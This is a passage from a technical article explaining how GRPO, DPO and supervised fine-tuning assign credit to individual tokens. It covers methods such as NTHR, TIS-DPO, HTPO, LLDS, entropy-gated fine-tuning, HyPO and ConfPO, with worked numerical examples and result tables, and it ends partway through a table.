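To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues gave models one question at a time. They used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, the larger one specialised in mathematics, and a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME competition. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and they kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. They then made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the right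 responses,

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\big[\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)\big]$$

and restored the original parameters $\theta$ before the next question. Here $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the update.

The right responses became less likely on a significant share of the DeepSeek model's questions. On many of the Qwen models' questions, they gained very little. Deng and colleagues use the term lazy likelihood displacement for both outcomes. It occurs for a right response $y^+$ if

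$$\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) < \log\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x) + \epsilon$$

for a small constant $\epsilon \geq 0$. With $\epsilon = 0$, only an actual fall counts, as in ordinary likelihood displacement. A larger $\epsilon$ also counts gains that are too small, so the number of affected responses depends on where one sets the line.

Deng and colleagues then repeated the updates with negative advantages set to zero, so that only the right responses contributed. The right responses gained much more probability, several times as much on many of the worst-affected questions. Some of this difference is expected, because the penalties on wrong responses had been limiting the gains. On some of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's questions, however, the right responses gained less without the penalties, so penalising wrong responses sometimes helps the right ones.

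The harm was greatest where the wrong responses were nearly correct. In one of the worst cases, the task was to find $10a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ were the numbers of points at which two pairs of graphs crossed. The model found $a = 2$ correctly but missed the single crossing of the second pair, and answered 20 instead of 21. In another, the task was to count the possible combinations for a lock with ten buttons. The DeepSeek model reached the correct answer, 770, several times but kept checking its work until it reached its length limit, so its response counted as wrong. Some wrong responses contained the right answer in the wrong format.

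These examples come from reading the most affected questions, which is weaker evidence than a count over all of them. But Deng and colleagues also derived a similarity measure for groups from Razin and colleagues' DPO theorem, and it partly predicted which questions would be most affected. Of the ten questions that scored highest on this measure, five were among the ten with the smallest $\Delta(x)$ for the DeepSeek model and six for the Qwen mathematics model, compared with about two expected by chance.

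As with DPO, a small or negative $\Delta(x)$ doesn't prove harm, because the sampled responses may have lost probability to other correct solutions.

### What happens without the penalties

Dropping all penalties on wrong responses raised the probability of most right responses in the single-update experiment, but it lowered the average score in full training runs. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 39.84 per cent, 1.3 points below the 41.14 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

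The size of this loss is uncertain. The models answered each problem only once, and about half of the difference comes from AIME, where the score fell by one problem out of 30. Most of the rest comes from a larger set of olympiad problems. The direction of the change matches Zhu and colleagues' results on training with wrong samples.

Weakening the penalty on all tokens of wrong responses also scored below ordinary GRPO, with an average of 40.00. Any improvement from reducing penalties must therefore depend on which tokens are chosen.

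### Sparing the tokens that correct responses share

Deng and colleagues choose the tokens with a score they call the negative token hidden reward, or NTHR. It estimates how much a penalty on one token of a wrong response would lower the probability of the right responses to the same question. For token $k'$ of wrong response $j$, the score is

$$s_{j,k'} = \sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\; h^+_{i,k}\cdot h^-_{j,k'}$$

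where $h^+_{i,k}$ and $h^-_{j,k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the two tokens. The sum runs over every token $k$ of every right response. The coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the dot product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is a list with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 minus the probability for the token that was actually there, and minus the probability for every other token.

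The arithmetic example shows how the score can separate a shared step from a mistake. Suppose a right response has the same wording but ends in 180. At the first partial result, the model gives "120" a probability of 0.40, "150" 0.40 and "180" 0.20. Both responses contain "120", so both errors are (0.6, −0.4, −0.2) and their dot product is +0.56. At the last number, the model gives "180" a probability of 0.75, "190" 0.20 and one other token 0.05. The error is (0.25, −0.20, −0.05) in the right response and (−0.75, 0.80, −0.05) in the wrong one, so their dot product is about −0.35.

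The contexts are identical, so the hidden embeddings are too, and $h^+\cdot h^-$ is positive at both positions. If we count only the matching positions, "120" has a positive score and "190" a negative one. Penalizing "120" would make the right response less likely, while penalizing "190" would make it more likely by freeing probability for "180".

To set a threshold, the method computes the same kind of score for the tokens of each right response, which measures how strongly the right responses support one another, and averages it over the response. The threshold is the lowest of these averages, multiplied by an adjustable factor that is 1 by default. A token of a wrong response qualifies for a lighter penalty if its score is above the threshold. With the default factor, this means the token influences the right responses more than an average token in the least supportive right response does.

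Finally, the program multiplies the advantage of each qualifying token by $\eta = 2\,|0.5 - p|$. If half of the group's responses are correct, $\eta$ is zero and these tokens receive no penalty. If two out of eight are correct, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the tokens' advantage goes from −0.58 to −0.29. All other tokens keep the full penalty. The calculation reuses embeddings that GRPO already produces, and took 22 of the 522 seconds in an average training step for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

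In one question, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but omitted 29 from the odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9. The high-scoring words in this response included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which belong to correct steps.

On every question in the single-update experiment, correct responses gained more probability when the penalty was removed from qualifying tokens than under ordinary GRPO. Removing it from the same number of random tokens brought only modest gains, which is good evidence that the score identifies the tokens responsible for the displacement. The evidence that removing the penalty makes models better at mathematics is weaker. The table shows average percentage scores on the five benchmarks.

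| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but small tests account for much of the difference. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 35.0 to 47.5 per cent on AMC, a set of 40 problems. Its entire average gain comes from solving five more of those problems, and its score on the 500-problem MATH500 fell slightly. Results also depended on $\eta$. With $\eta = p$, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with NTHR than with GRPO.

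NTHR estimates a token's quality from the checker's verdicts on whole responses and from similarity to the responses that passed, so it can mislabel a token in either direction. If a correct response contains a mistake that didn't affect its answer, the same mistake in an incorrect response may get a lighter penalty. A sound step in an incorrect response may get a low score and keep the full penalty if none of the correct responses used the same method.

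### Weights from two contrasting models

DPO has only one preferred response per pair, so it offers fewer examples of correct steps. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, compare two models instead. One model, $\pi^+$, leans towards good responses and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. The weight of a token $y_t$ depends on which of them finds it more likely:

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

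The clamp keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. The loss then multiplies each token's log-ratio by its weight.

Suppose $\pi^+$ gives "190" a probability of 0.1 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.3. The logarithm of their ratio is about −1.10, the clamp raises it to −0.5, and the weight is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A token that is equally likely under both models has a weight of 1, and one that is much more likely under $\pi^+$ has a weight of about 0.22. Every token of a rejected response still gets some penalty, but the largest weight is more than seven times the smallest.

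Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model opposite instructions, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. They then trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and tested them with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe.

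| Source of the weights | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Opposite instructions | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuning on each kind of response | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| DPO in both directions | 96.7 | 98.7 |

Helpfulness scores barely changed. The safety gains are large, but more accurate credit assignment may not explain all of them. Weights in preferred responses can reach about 4.5, so the method may also update the model more strongly overall. A control with all weights set to 1 reached 74.9 per cent on LLaMA2-7B, but that value doesn't match the average of the estimated weights.

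Another control, with random weights, reached only 21 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as random numbers between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that description is literal, about a quarter of the weights were negative and would have trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens, so the poor result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimated weights.

TIS-DPO gets its evidence of quality from the preference labels or, in the version that needs the least compute, from the instructions. A model trained on many labelled pairs learns which words tend to occur in good responses. This works well for safety, where the wording often reveals the problem. In one rejected response explaining how to use hacked customer data for marketing, the words that promoted the plan had high weights.

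The same approach may fail for the arithmetic slip. If the contrasting models differ mainly in tone, both will give "190" about the same probability, so it will get no extra weight. They can also reward a word because it is common in preferred responses, even where it is out of place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights contain noise, and they attribute the weak results of the opposite instructions to differences between the dataset's responses and those the model would write itself. When the model wrote the training data, this version did better, with 68.3 per cent of responses judged safe, compared with 49.8 per cent for DPO.

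### Uncertainty as a sign of where a solution went wrong

In *HTPO*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the tokens where a solution could have taken a different course. They sort tokens into eight groups by whether the model gets the question wrong more than half the time, whether the response is correct, and whether the token is among the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in its response. High-entropy tokens are often words such as "however" or "wait", which can send the reasoning in a new direction.

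In wrong responses, HTPO leaves the ordinary penalty on low-entropy tokens unchanged. Clipping normally stops the penalty once a token has lost 20 per cent of its probability, but HTPO keeps penalising high-entropy tokens beyond that point, with the penalty's weight fixed at 0.8.

Ranking tokens by entropy can single out the wrong one, as the arithmetic example shows. With the probabilities used above, the entropy is about 1.05 nats at "120", a sound choice of method, and 0.69 at "190", the mistake, so the sound choice ranks higher. A confident mistake would rank lower still. Entropy shows where the model was undecided but not whether it chose badly, so HTPO's only evidence of quality is the verdict on the final answer.

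HTPO still improved accuracy. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base scored an average of 46.6 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for DAPO, the method HTPO builds on. The version of Qwen3-8B already trained to follow instructions improved from 65.0 to 67.0 per cent. Yao and colleagues averaged scores over 32 answers per problem and three runs, so these figures are more reliable than NTHR's.

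They also tested changing the penalty for individual groups on two years of AIME problems. Extending the penalty on high-entropy tokens in wrong responses to hard questions raised the average score from 28.6 to 32.6 per cent, the largest gain from any one group. The same change for easy questions raised it to 30.9 per cent.

NTHR would reduce the penalty on "120" and HTPO might extend it, yet both methods have higher average scores than their baselines. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method has found the faulty tokens. Penalising uncertain choices may instead help by making the model try other approaches, whether or not the original one was at fault. Yao and colleagues attribute their results to a better balance between trying new approaches and using known ones, and leave finer credit for individual tokens outside the scope of their work. A direct test of whether a method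 penalises the right tokens would need solutions in which a person or a program has marked the first wrong step.

Penalties can also differ between whole wrong responses. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) increases the penalty for wrong answers that recur within a group of responses and reduces it for rare ones. If four of six wrong responses say 190 and two say 200, the penalty grows by about 5 per cent for the responses that say 190 and shrinks by about 10 per cent for those that say 200. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 54.1 per cent. The penalty still applies to every token of a wrong response, including "120 + 60".

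### When the problem compounds: search agents

Misplaced penalties matter more when a model takes several actions before it gets a reward. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes some reasoning and a search query, reads the retrieved passages, and then searches again or answers. GRPO rewards only the final answer, which must match the expected text exactly. The model didn't write the retrieved passages, so training leaves them out of the loss.

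The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward collapsed to zero within 300 steps for all four models.

In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in detail, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After that, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and training broke down. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the early decline.

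The first search query explains much of the pattern. As training progressed, the model got better at searching, so more of its wrong responses began with a good search. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right response had. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong responses began with a correct search. GRPO penalised these searches along with the wrong answers that followed, and the probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second.

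Two responses to the question "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?" used nearly the same query and found much the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland". The exact-match rule marked the second answer wrong because it lacked one word, so the whole response received a penalty, including its good search.

Retrieved text makes the problem worse. It differs from what the model would write, so the model assigns lower probabilities to its own words after reading it. Each additional search lowers these probabilities further. Penalties affect improbable tokens most, as the table of logit changes above illustrates, so once they have made the model's actions less probable, further penalties have a larger effect. Deng and colleagues call this a "death spiral". Even small losses compound, so an action that loses 2 per cent of its probability at every update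 keeps only 30 per cent of its original probability after 60 updates.

They repeated the single-update test on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, one more update lowered the probability of the right responses on over half of the questions. By then, some wrong responses had become long stretches of nonsense. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote hundreds of meaningless words before making a valid search, and then gave the wrong answer.

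Their remedy, LLDS, protects good responses instead of identifying the faulty tokens in bad ones. It adds a term to the loss whenever an action in a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less probable than it was under the policy that generated it. The term applies only to the tokens in that action that lost probability. LLDS prevented collapse in all four models. The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse.

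| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter base model still searched only once per question. Weakening the protection for the words in its final answer led it to search more often and raised its score to 44.0 per cent.

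At one twentieth of its usual strength, the added term delayed the collapse of the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model only from about step 200 to about step 220. This dependence on strength supports the view that falling probabilities help to cause the collapse. However, a term that resists falls in probability also limits how much the policy changes overall, which could stabilise training whatever the original cause. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on wrong responses with very low probability, or on the mismatch between the training and generation software.

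PPO, which uses a second network to score individual tokens, is more stable than GRPO in similar search training. This fits the idea that poor credit assignment causes GRPO's instability, though the two algorithms differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues suggest rewarding individual turns in future work. A training run that removed the penalty only from correct searches in wrong responses would test the explanation more directly. The retrieved documents can already be used to identify those searches.

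## Is the model's own confidence evidence that its old behaviour was right?

Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question requires checking several answers. The model's confidence is easier to obtain because the model already computes a probability for every token. Researchers have used it in opposite ways. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia, but the label is Canberra. Some treat the 0.98 as a sign of knowledge and make the update smaller, while others treat it as a sign of an entrenched mistake and make the update larger.

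### Protecting confident predictions

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, take the first approach. They work on supervised fine-tuning. At each position $t$ they look at the probability of the target token and at the entropy of the whole prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

where $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Low entropy means that a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the target's probability is low as well, the target isn't one of those few, and Diao and colleagues call this a confident conflict.

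The usual loss in supervised fine-tuning is the cross-entropy, $-\log P_t(y_t)$ for target $y_t$. If Sydney has probability 0.98, Canberra 0.01 and one other token 0.01, a gradient step of size 1 towards Canberra raises its logit by 0.99 and lowers Sydney's by 0.98. The gradient with respect to the logits is about 57 times as long as it would be if Sydney were the target.

Most of the gradient's length comes from the target's low probability. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens, Canberra would still have 0.01, and the gradient would be only about 30 per cent shorter. The two cases differ more in how far training has to go. In the even distribution, Canberra's logit would start equal to the others, but when the model is confident in Sydney, training has to close a logit gap of $\ln 98$, or about 4.6. Diao and colleagues argue that closing such gaps takes large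 changes to weights that other predictions also use.

They tested this by leaving out the loss on every token in the bottom 15 per cent for both entropy and probability. The usual decline on general benchmarks almost disappeared. Their full method replaces the cut-off with a gate that multiplies each token's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \tilde H_t\,\log P_t(y_t), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

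The numerator is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. The gate is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all 20 tokens are equally likely. An even choice between two tokens gives a gate of only 0.23.

The mathematics runs used 19,000 problems and a much larger model's solutions, all of which had correct final answers. The table shows average scores on the training subject and on three general tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

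| Model and subject | Subject: before | Ordinary | Gated | General: before | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
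| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The gate prevented between a third and three quarters of the general decline and lowered scores on the subject itself by at most one point. Much of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's general decline after training on mathematics came from the pronoun test, where ordinary training lowered the score from 85.2 to 74.5 and gated training lowered it to 83.7.

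These results are good evidence that overriding confident predictions harms other abilities, but much weaker evidence that the predictions were right. Many of the confident conflicts involved names such as "Jayden", rare terms or noise in the data. If a model expects one name in a word problem and the text uses another, neither name is an error. In such cases, confidence indicates how much a change will harm the model's other abilities, whether or not the old token was better.

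A stricter variant discarded the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the target's probability. It scored 65.6 in mathematics, below the 68.3 that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored before this training. Diao and colleagues conclude that confident conflicts also contain material the model needs to learn.

### The gate and the capital of Australia

When the model assigns Sydney a probability of 0.98, the entropy is about 0.11 nats and the gate is 0.037. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 towards Canberra lowers Sydney's probability from 0.98 to 0.91 and raises Canberra's from 0.01 to 0.07. The gated step lowers Sydney's only to 0.979 and raises Canberra's only to 0.011.

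If the model instead gives Canberra 0.98 and a faulty label names Sydney, all these numbers stay the same, as in the earlier two-city table. The gate therefore slows the correction of a confident error exactly as much as the damage from a wrong label. If the model gave Sydney 0.6, the gate would be 0.30, so this milder error would get eight times the weight of the more confident one.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the gate hinders training meant to override what a model has learned, such as the correction of outdated facts, and that it protects the errors of a confidently wrong model. They recommend ordinary fine-tuning for the first case and suggest better-calibrated confidence as future work on the second. They are less careful in their appendix, where they count it as an advantage that the gate lowers the loss on a token if the model becomes overconfident about a falsehood during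 training. By their own formula, this weakens the effect of the label that could remove the falsehood.

Part of the analysis carries over to preference training. DPO pushes up a preferred response with the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the pair's weight, so preferred responses that the model didn't write can contain confident conflicts with the same large gradients. In a rejected response, the gradient at such a token has the same length and the opposite direction, and the squeezing effect is strongest there. Conflicts are rare in on-policy data because a model seldom samples a token it gives a probability of 0.01. But Diao and colleagues tested the gate only in supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show that it would reduce forgetting in DPO.

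### Giving confident mistakes more training

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) starts from nearly the same cases but recommends the opposite treatment. It flags a multiple-choice question as a high-confidence error if the model gives a probability above a threshold $T$ to an answer that differs from the label. With $T$ at 0.9, the question where the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 is flagged. According to the paper, such errors tend to resist fine-tuning, and its remedy is more pretraining on text about the disputed facts before fine-tuning resumes.

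The flag depends entirely on the label. If the label is wrong, the extra training teaches the model the mistake.

Confident errors are hard to correct in on-policy training too. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 and Canberra 0.01, a group of eight one-word answers will include Canberra only about 8 per cent of the time. The other groups give GRPO no training signal, and even in a mixed group the penalty on each near-certain "Sydney" is small.

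*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) measures the confidence a model gains during training by comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO, a substantial fraction of the wrong responses became much more probable than they had been at the start. GRPO penalises these responses no more than other wrong ones, so the paper proposes a heavier penalty for them. It argues that a general KL penalty can't replace this one, because a KL penalty also holds back growing confidence in correct solutions.

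This use of confidence is safer than it looks, because the checker has already marked the response wrong and confidence determines only the size of the penalty. It becomes dangerous when the checker rejects good answers, as the exact-match rule did with "North Queensland". A heavier penalty on confident responses would then fall hardest on answers the model had learned well.

Giving extra weight to tokens the model gets wrong may also make noise in the training text more harmful. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) compared several ways of weighting tokens when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong in mathematics. The method that emphasised tokens the model was getting wrong left it with the highest entropy on competition problems. The paper suggests that this emphasis amplified noisy labels, though higher entropy alone doesn't show that the answers got worse.

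### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

DPO's weight for each pair compares the policy's margin with the reference model's. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The weight on the pair's gradient is

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

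At the start of training the two models are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, including pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. The weight then shrinks for any pair whose margin has improved.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this affects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3 and training has raised $\Delta_\theta$ to −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, yet the weight has already dropped to 0.12. They call this "premature satisfaction".

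The example uses an unusually large $\beta$. The main controlled comparison used $\beta = 0.01$, at which the weight falls to 0.12 only when the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's by 200 nats. Margins can be large because the log-probabilities of long responses add up over hundreds of tokens, but the weight fades less than the example suggests.

Their remedy, HyPO, sets $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero whenever it is negative. The weight in the example becomes 0.73. HyPO is identical to DPO on all other pairs, so it uses the reference model's confidence only where that confidence agrees with the label.

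Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using the same settings. The preferred response was the more probable one in 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4 per cent after HyPO, which still left about 40 per cent in the wrong order. HyPO also won 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with an automated judge. Yuan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 41 per cent over DPO for their complete recipe, which also includes a better reference model and an extra margin.

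Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already found that DPO seldom reverses a wrong ranking. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked training pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already ranked correctly.

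A short calculation explains how the loss can improve so much without a reversal. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $d$ nats, then $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -d$, and the order changes when $\Delta_\theta$ reaches zero. At that point the pair's loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 before the order changes for a pair with $d = 10$, and to 0.007 for a pair with $d = 50$.

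Some of these "wrong" rankings only reflect length. A preferred response of 200 tokens that averages −1 nat per token has a log-probability of −200, and a rejected one of 100 tokens that averages −1.5 has −150. The preferred response is less probable overall, although its tokens are more probable on average. Yuan and colleagues don't correct for length when they report that even a strong reference model ranks about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues report that, on one dataset, four widely used models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 53 to 54 per cent by average log-probability per token.

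A model that ranks two responses in the wrong order does not necessarily behave badly, since it may now write a third response that is better than either. Conversely, as Chen and colleagues' models moved far from the reference model, their win rates fell even though their rankings kept improving.

Chen and colleagues also derive the margin that perfectly optimised DPO would reach. If a share $\alpha$ of all raters prefers $y_w$, and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is

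$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This treats the reference model's confidence as evidence and adds the raters' judgement to it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60 per cent majority adds 4 nats to the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one, and a 90 per cent majority adds 22. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 nats higher, only the 90 per cent majority reverses the order.

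That would be a reasonable compromise, but most datasets record only one judgement per pair or only the majority's choice. If $\alpha$ is set to 1, the second term is infinite and the reference model's confidence eventually has no effect. Real training stops long before that. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly on a dataset where the ideal solution would have reached at least 90. In practice, the effect of the reference model's confidence therefore depends heavily on when training ends.

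HyPO has the opposite weakness to the entropy gate. Yuan and colleagues concede that if the reference model is right and the label is wrong, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the error than DPO does.

### Training only the less probable tokens

A training method can also use the model's confidence to choose which tokens to train on. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) modifies SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token. In each response, ConfPO trains only on the tokens whose probability is at or below the mean for that response. It repeats this selection throughout training, using the current policy's probabilities.

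This is because less probable tokens tend to have longer gradients, as in the earlier four-token example. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this in their runs, where a few tokens had far longer gradients than the rest. They treat long gradients as a sign of useful information, whereas Diao and colleagues treat those at confident conflicts as the cause of forgetting. If a preferred response contained "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, ConfPO would select the token, but the entropy gate would almost eliminate its effect on training.

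The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. The random control trained on the same share of tokens as ConfPO, but on randomly chosen ones.

| Model | All tokens (SimPO) | Random tokens | Less probable tokens (ConfPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |

ConfPO selected about 40 per cent of tokens at first and between 45 and 49 per cent by the end. It improved the two models by about 3 points each on Arena-Hard. The gains were smaller for the instruction-tuned versions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. Applying the selection to DPO raised the base models' win rates by 4 to 5 points, though the ordinary DPO models in that comparison were checkpoints from another research group.

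The random control shows that the benefit depends on which tokens are used, not merely on training on fewer of them. In another run, a model trained only on tokens above the mean learned to tell preferred from rejected responses, but its win rate didn't improve.

Neither control shows that the selected tokens were bad in the rejected responses or good in the preferred ones. In the earlier calculation "12 × 15 = 120 + 60 = 190", the five tokens after the first equals sign have a mean probability of 0.70. ConfPO would select the two below that mean, "120" at 0.40 and the mistake "190" at 0.20. If the model had given "190" a probability of 0.97, the mean would have been 0.86 and ConfPO would have selected only "120", which is correct. Low probability, like high entropy in HTPO, shows where the model was undecided but not whether it chose badly.

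### Calibration and label noise

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with a probability of 0.98 are right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's answer differs from the label. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy at its stated level of confidence and $\epsilon$ the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that the model is right is

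$$\frac{q\,\epsilon}{q\,\epsilon + (1-q)(1-\epsilon)}$$

The table applies this to a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.98.

| Share of wrong labels | Calibrated model, right 98% of the time | Overconfident model, right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 84% | 21% |

The model deserves more trust than the label only if it is more accurate, that is, if $q > 1-\epsilon$. A calibrated model's confidence of 0.98 is therefore a good reason to trust it over careless labels, but a poor reason to trust it over carefully checked ones. For the overconfident model, the label is more accurate in every row of the table.

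Chen and colleagues found weak evidence that a label may be doubtful when the reference model disagrees with it. Among the examples they printed, the pairs that DPO learned easily generally had less ambiguous labels than the hard pairs, on which the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response. But the hard pairs were also much longer, and length alone can produce a strong ranking.

The model has to be calibrated on the kind of question at issue. A model may be calibrated on geography overall and still be overconfident about capitals that are less famous than another city in the same country. Training can also change calibration, as the growing confidence in wrong answers under GRPO shows, so a measurement from before training may not apply later. Calibration means little for a token such as "Jayden", or for the wording of an open-ended answer, because there is no fact for the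 probability to match.

A developer can estimate the quantity in the table by having people check a sample of confident disagreements. If the label is right in 95 cases out of 100, an entropy gate will mostly delay corrections. If it is right in only 30, giving these cases extra weight will mostly teach errors. The sample won't reveal mistakes that the model and the label share. When both favour Sydney, there is no disagreement to check, and training makes the wrong answer even more likely.

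## Can the loss suppress rejected responses and spare preferred ones?

Most preference losses treat the label as correct. If it is, the loss still has to lower the probability of the rejected response without also lowering that of the preferred one. DPO gives equal weight to raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Several later losses change this balance, and the ratio of the two weights makes them easy to compare.

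If a loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses, a gradient-descent step moves the parameters in the direction

$$d_w\,g_+ - d_l\,g_-$$

where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are again the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. The weight $d_w$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the preferred log-probability rises, and $d_l$ is the rate at which it falls as the rejected one falls. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, a paper at ICML 2026, write thirteen losses in this form. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

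$$\text{preferred: } d_w\|g_+\|^2 - d_l\,g_+\cdot g_-, \qquad \text{rejected: } d_w\,g_+\cdot g_- - d_l\|g_-\|^2$$

Suppose the squared gradient lengths are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one, and the dot product of the two gradients is 1.5. In the table, the preferred weight stays at 1 while the penalty on the rejected response decreases with each row.

| Rejected weight | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
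|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
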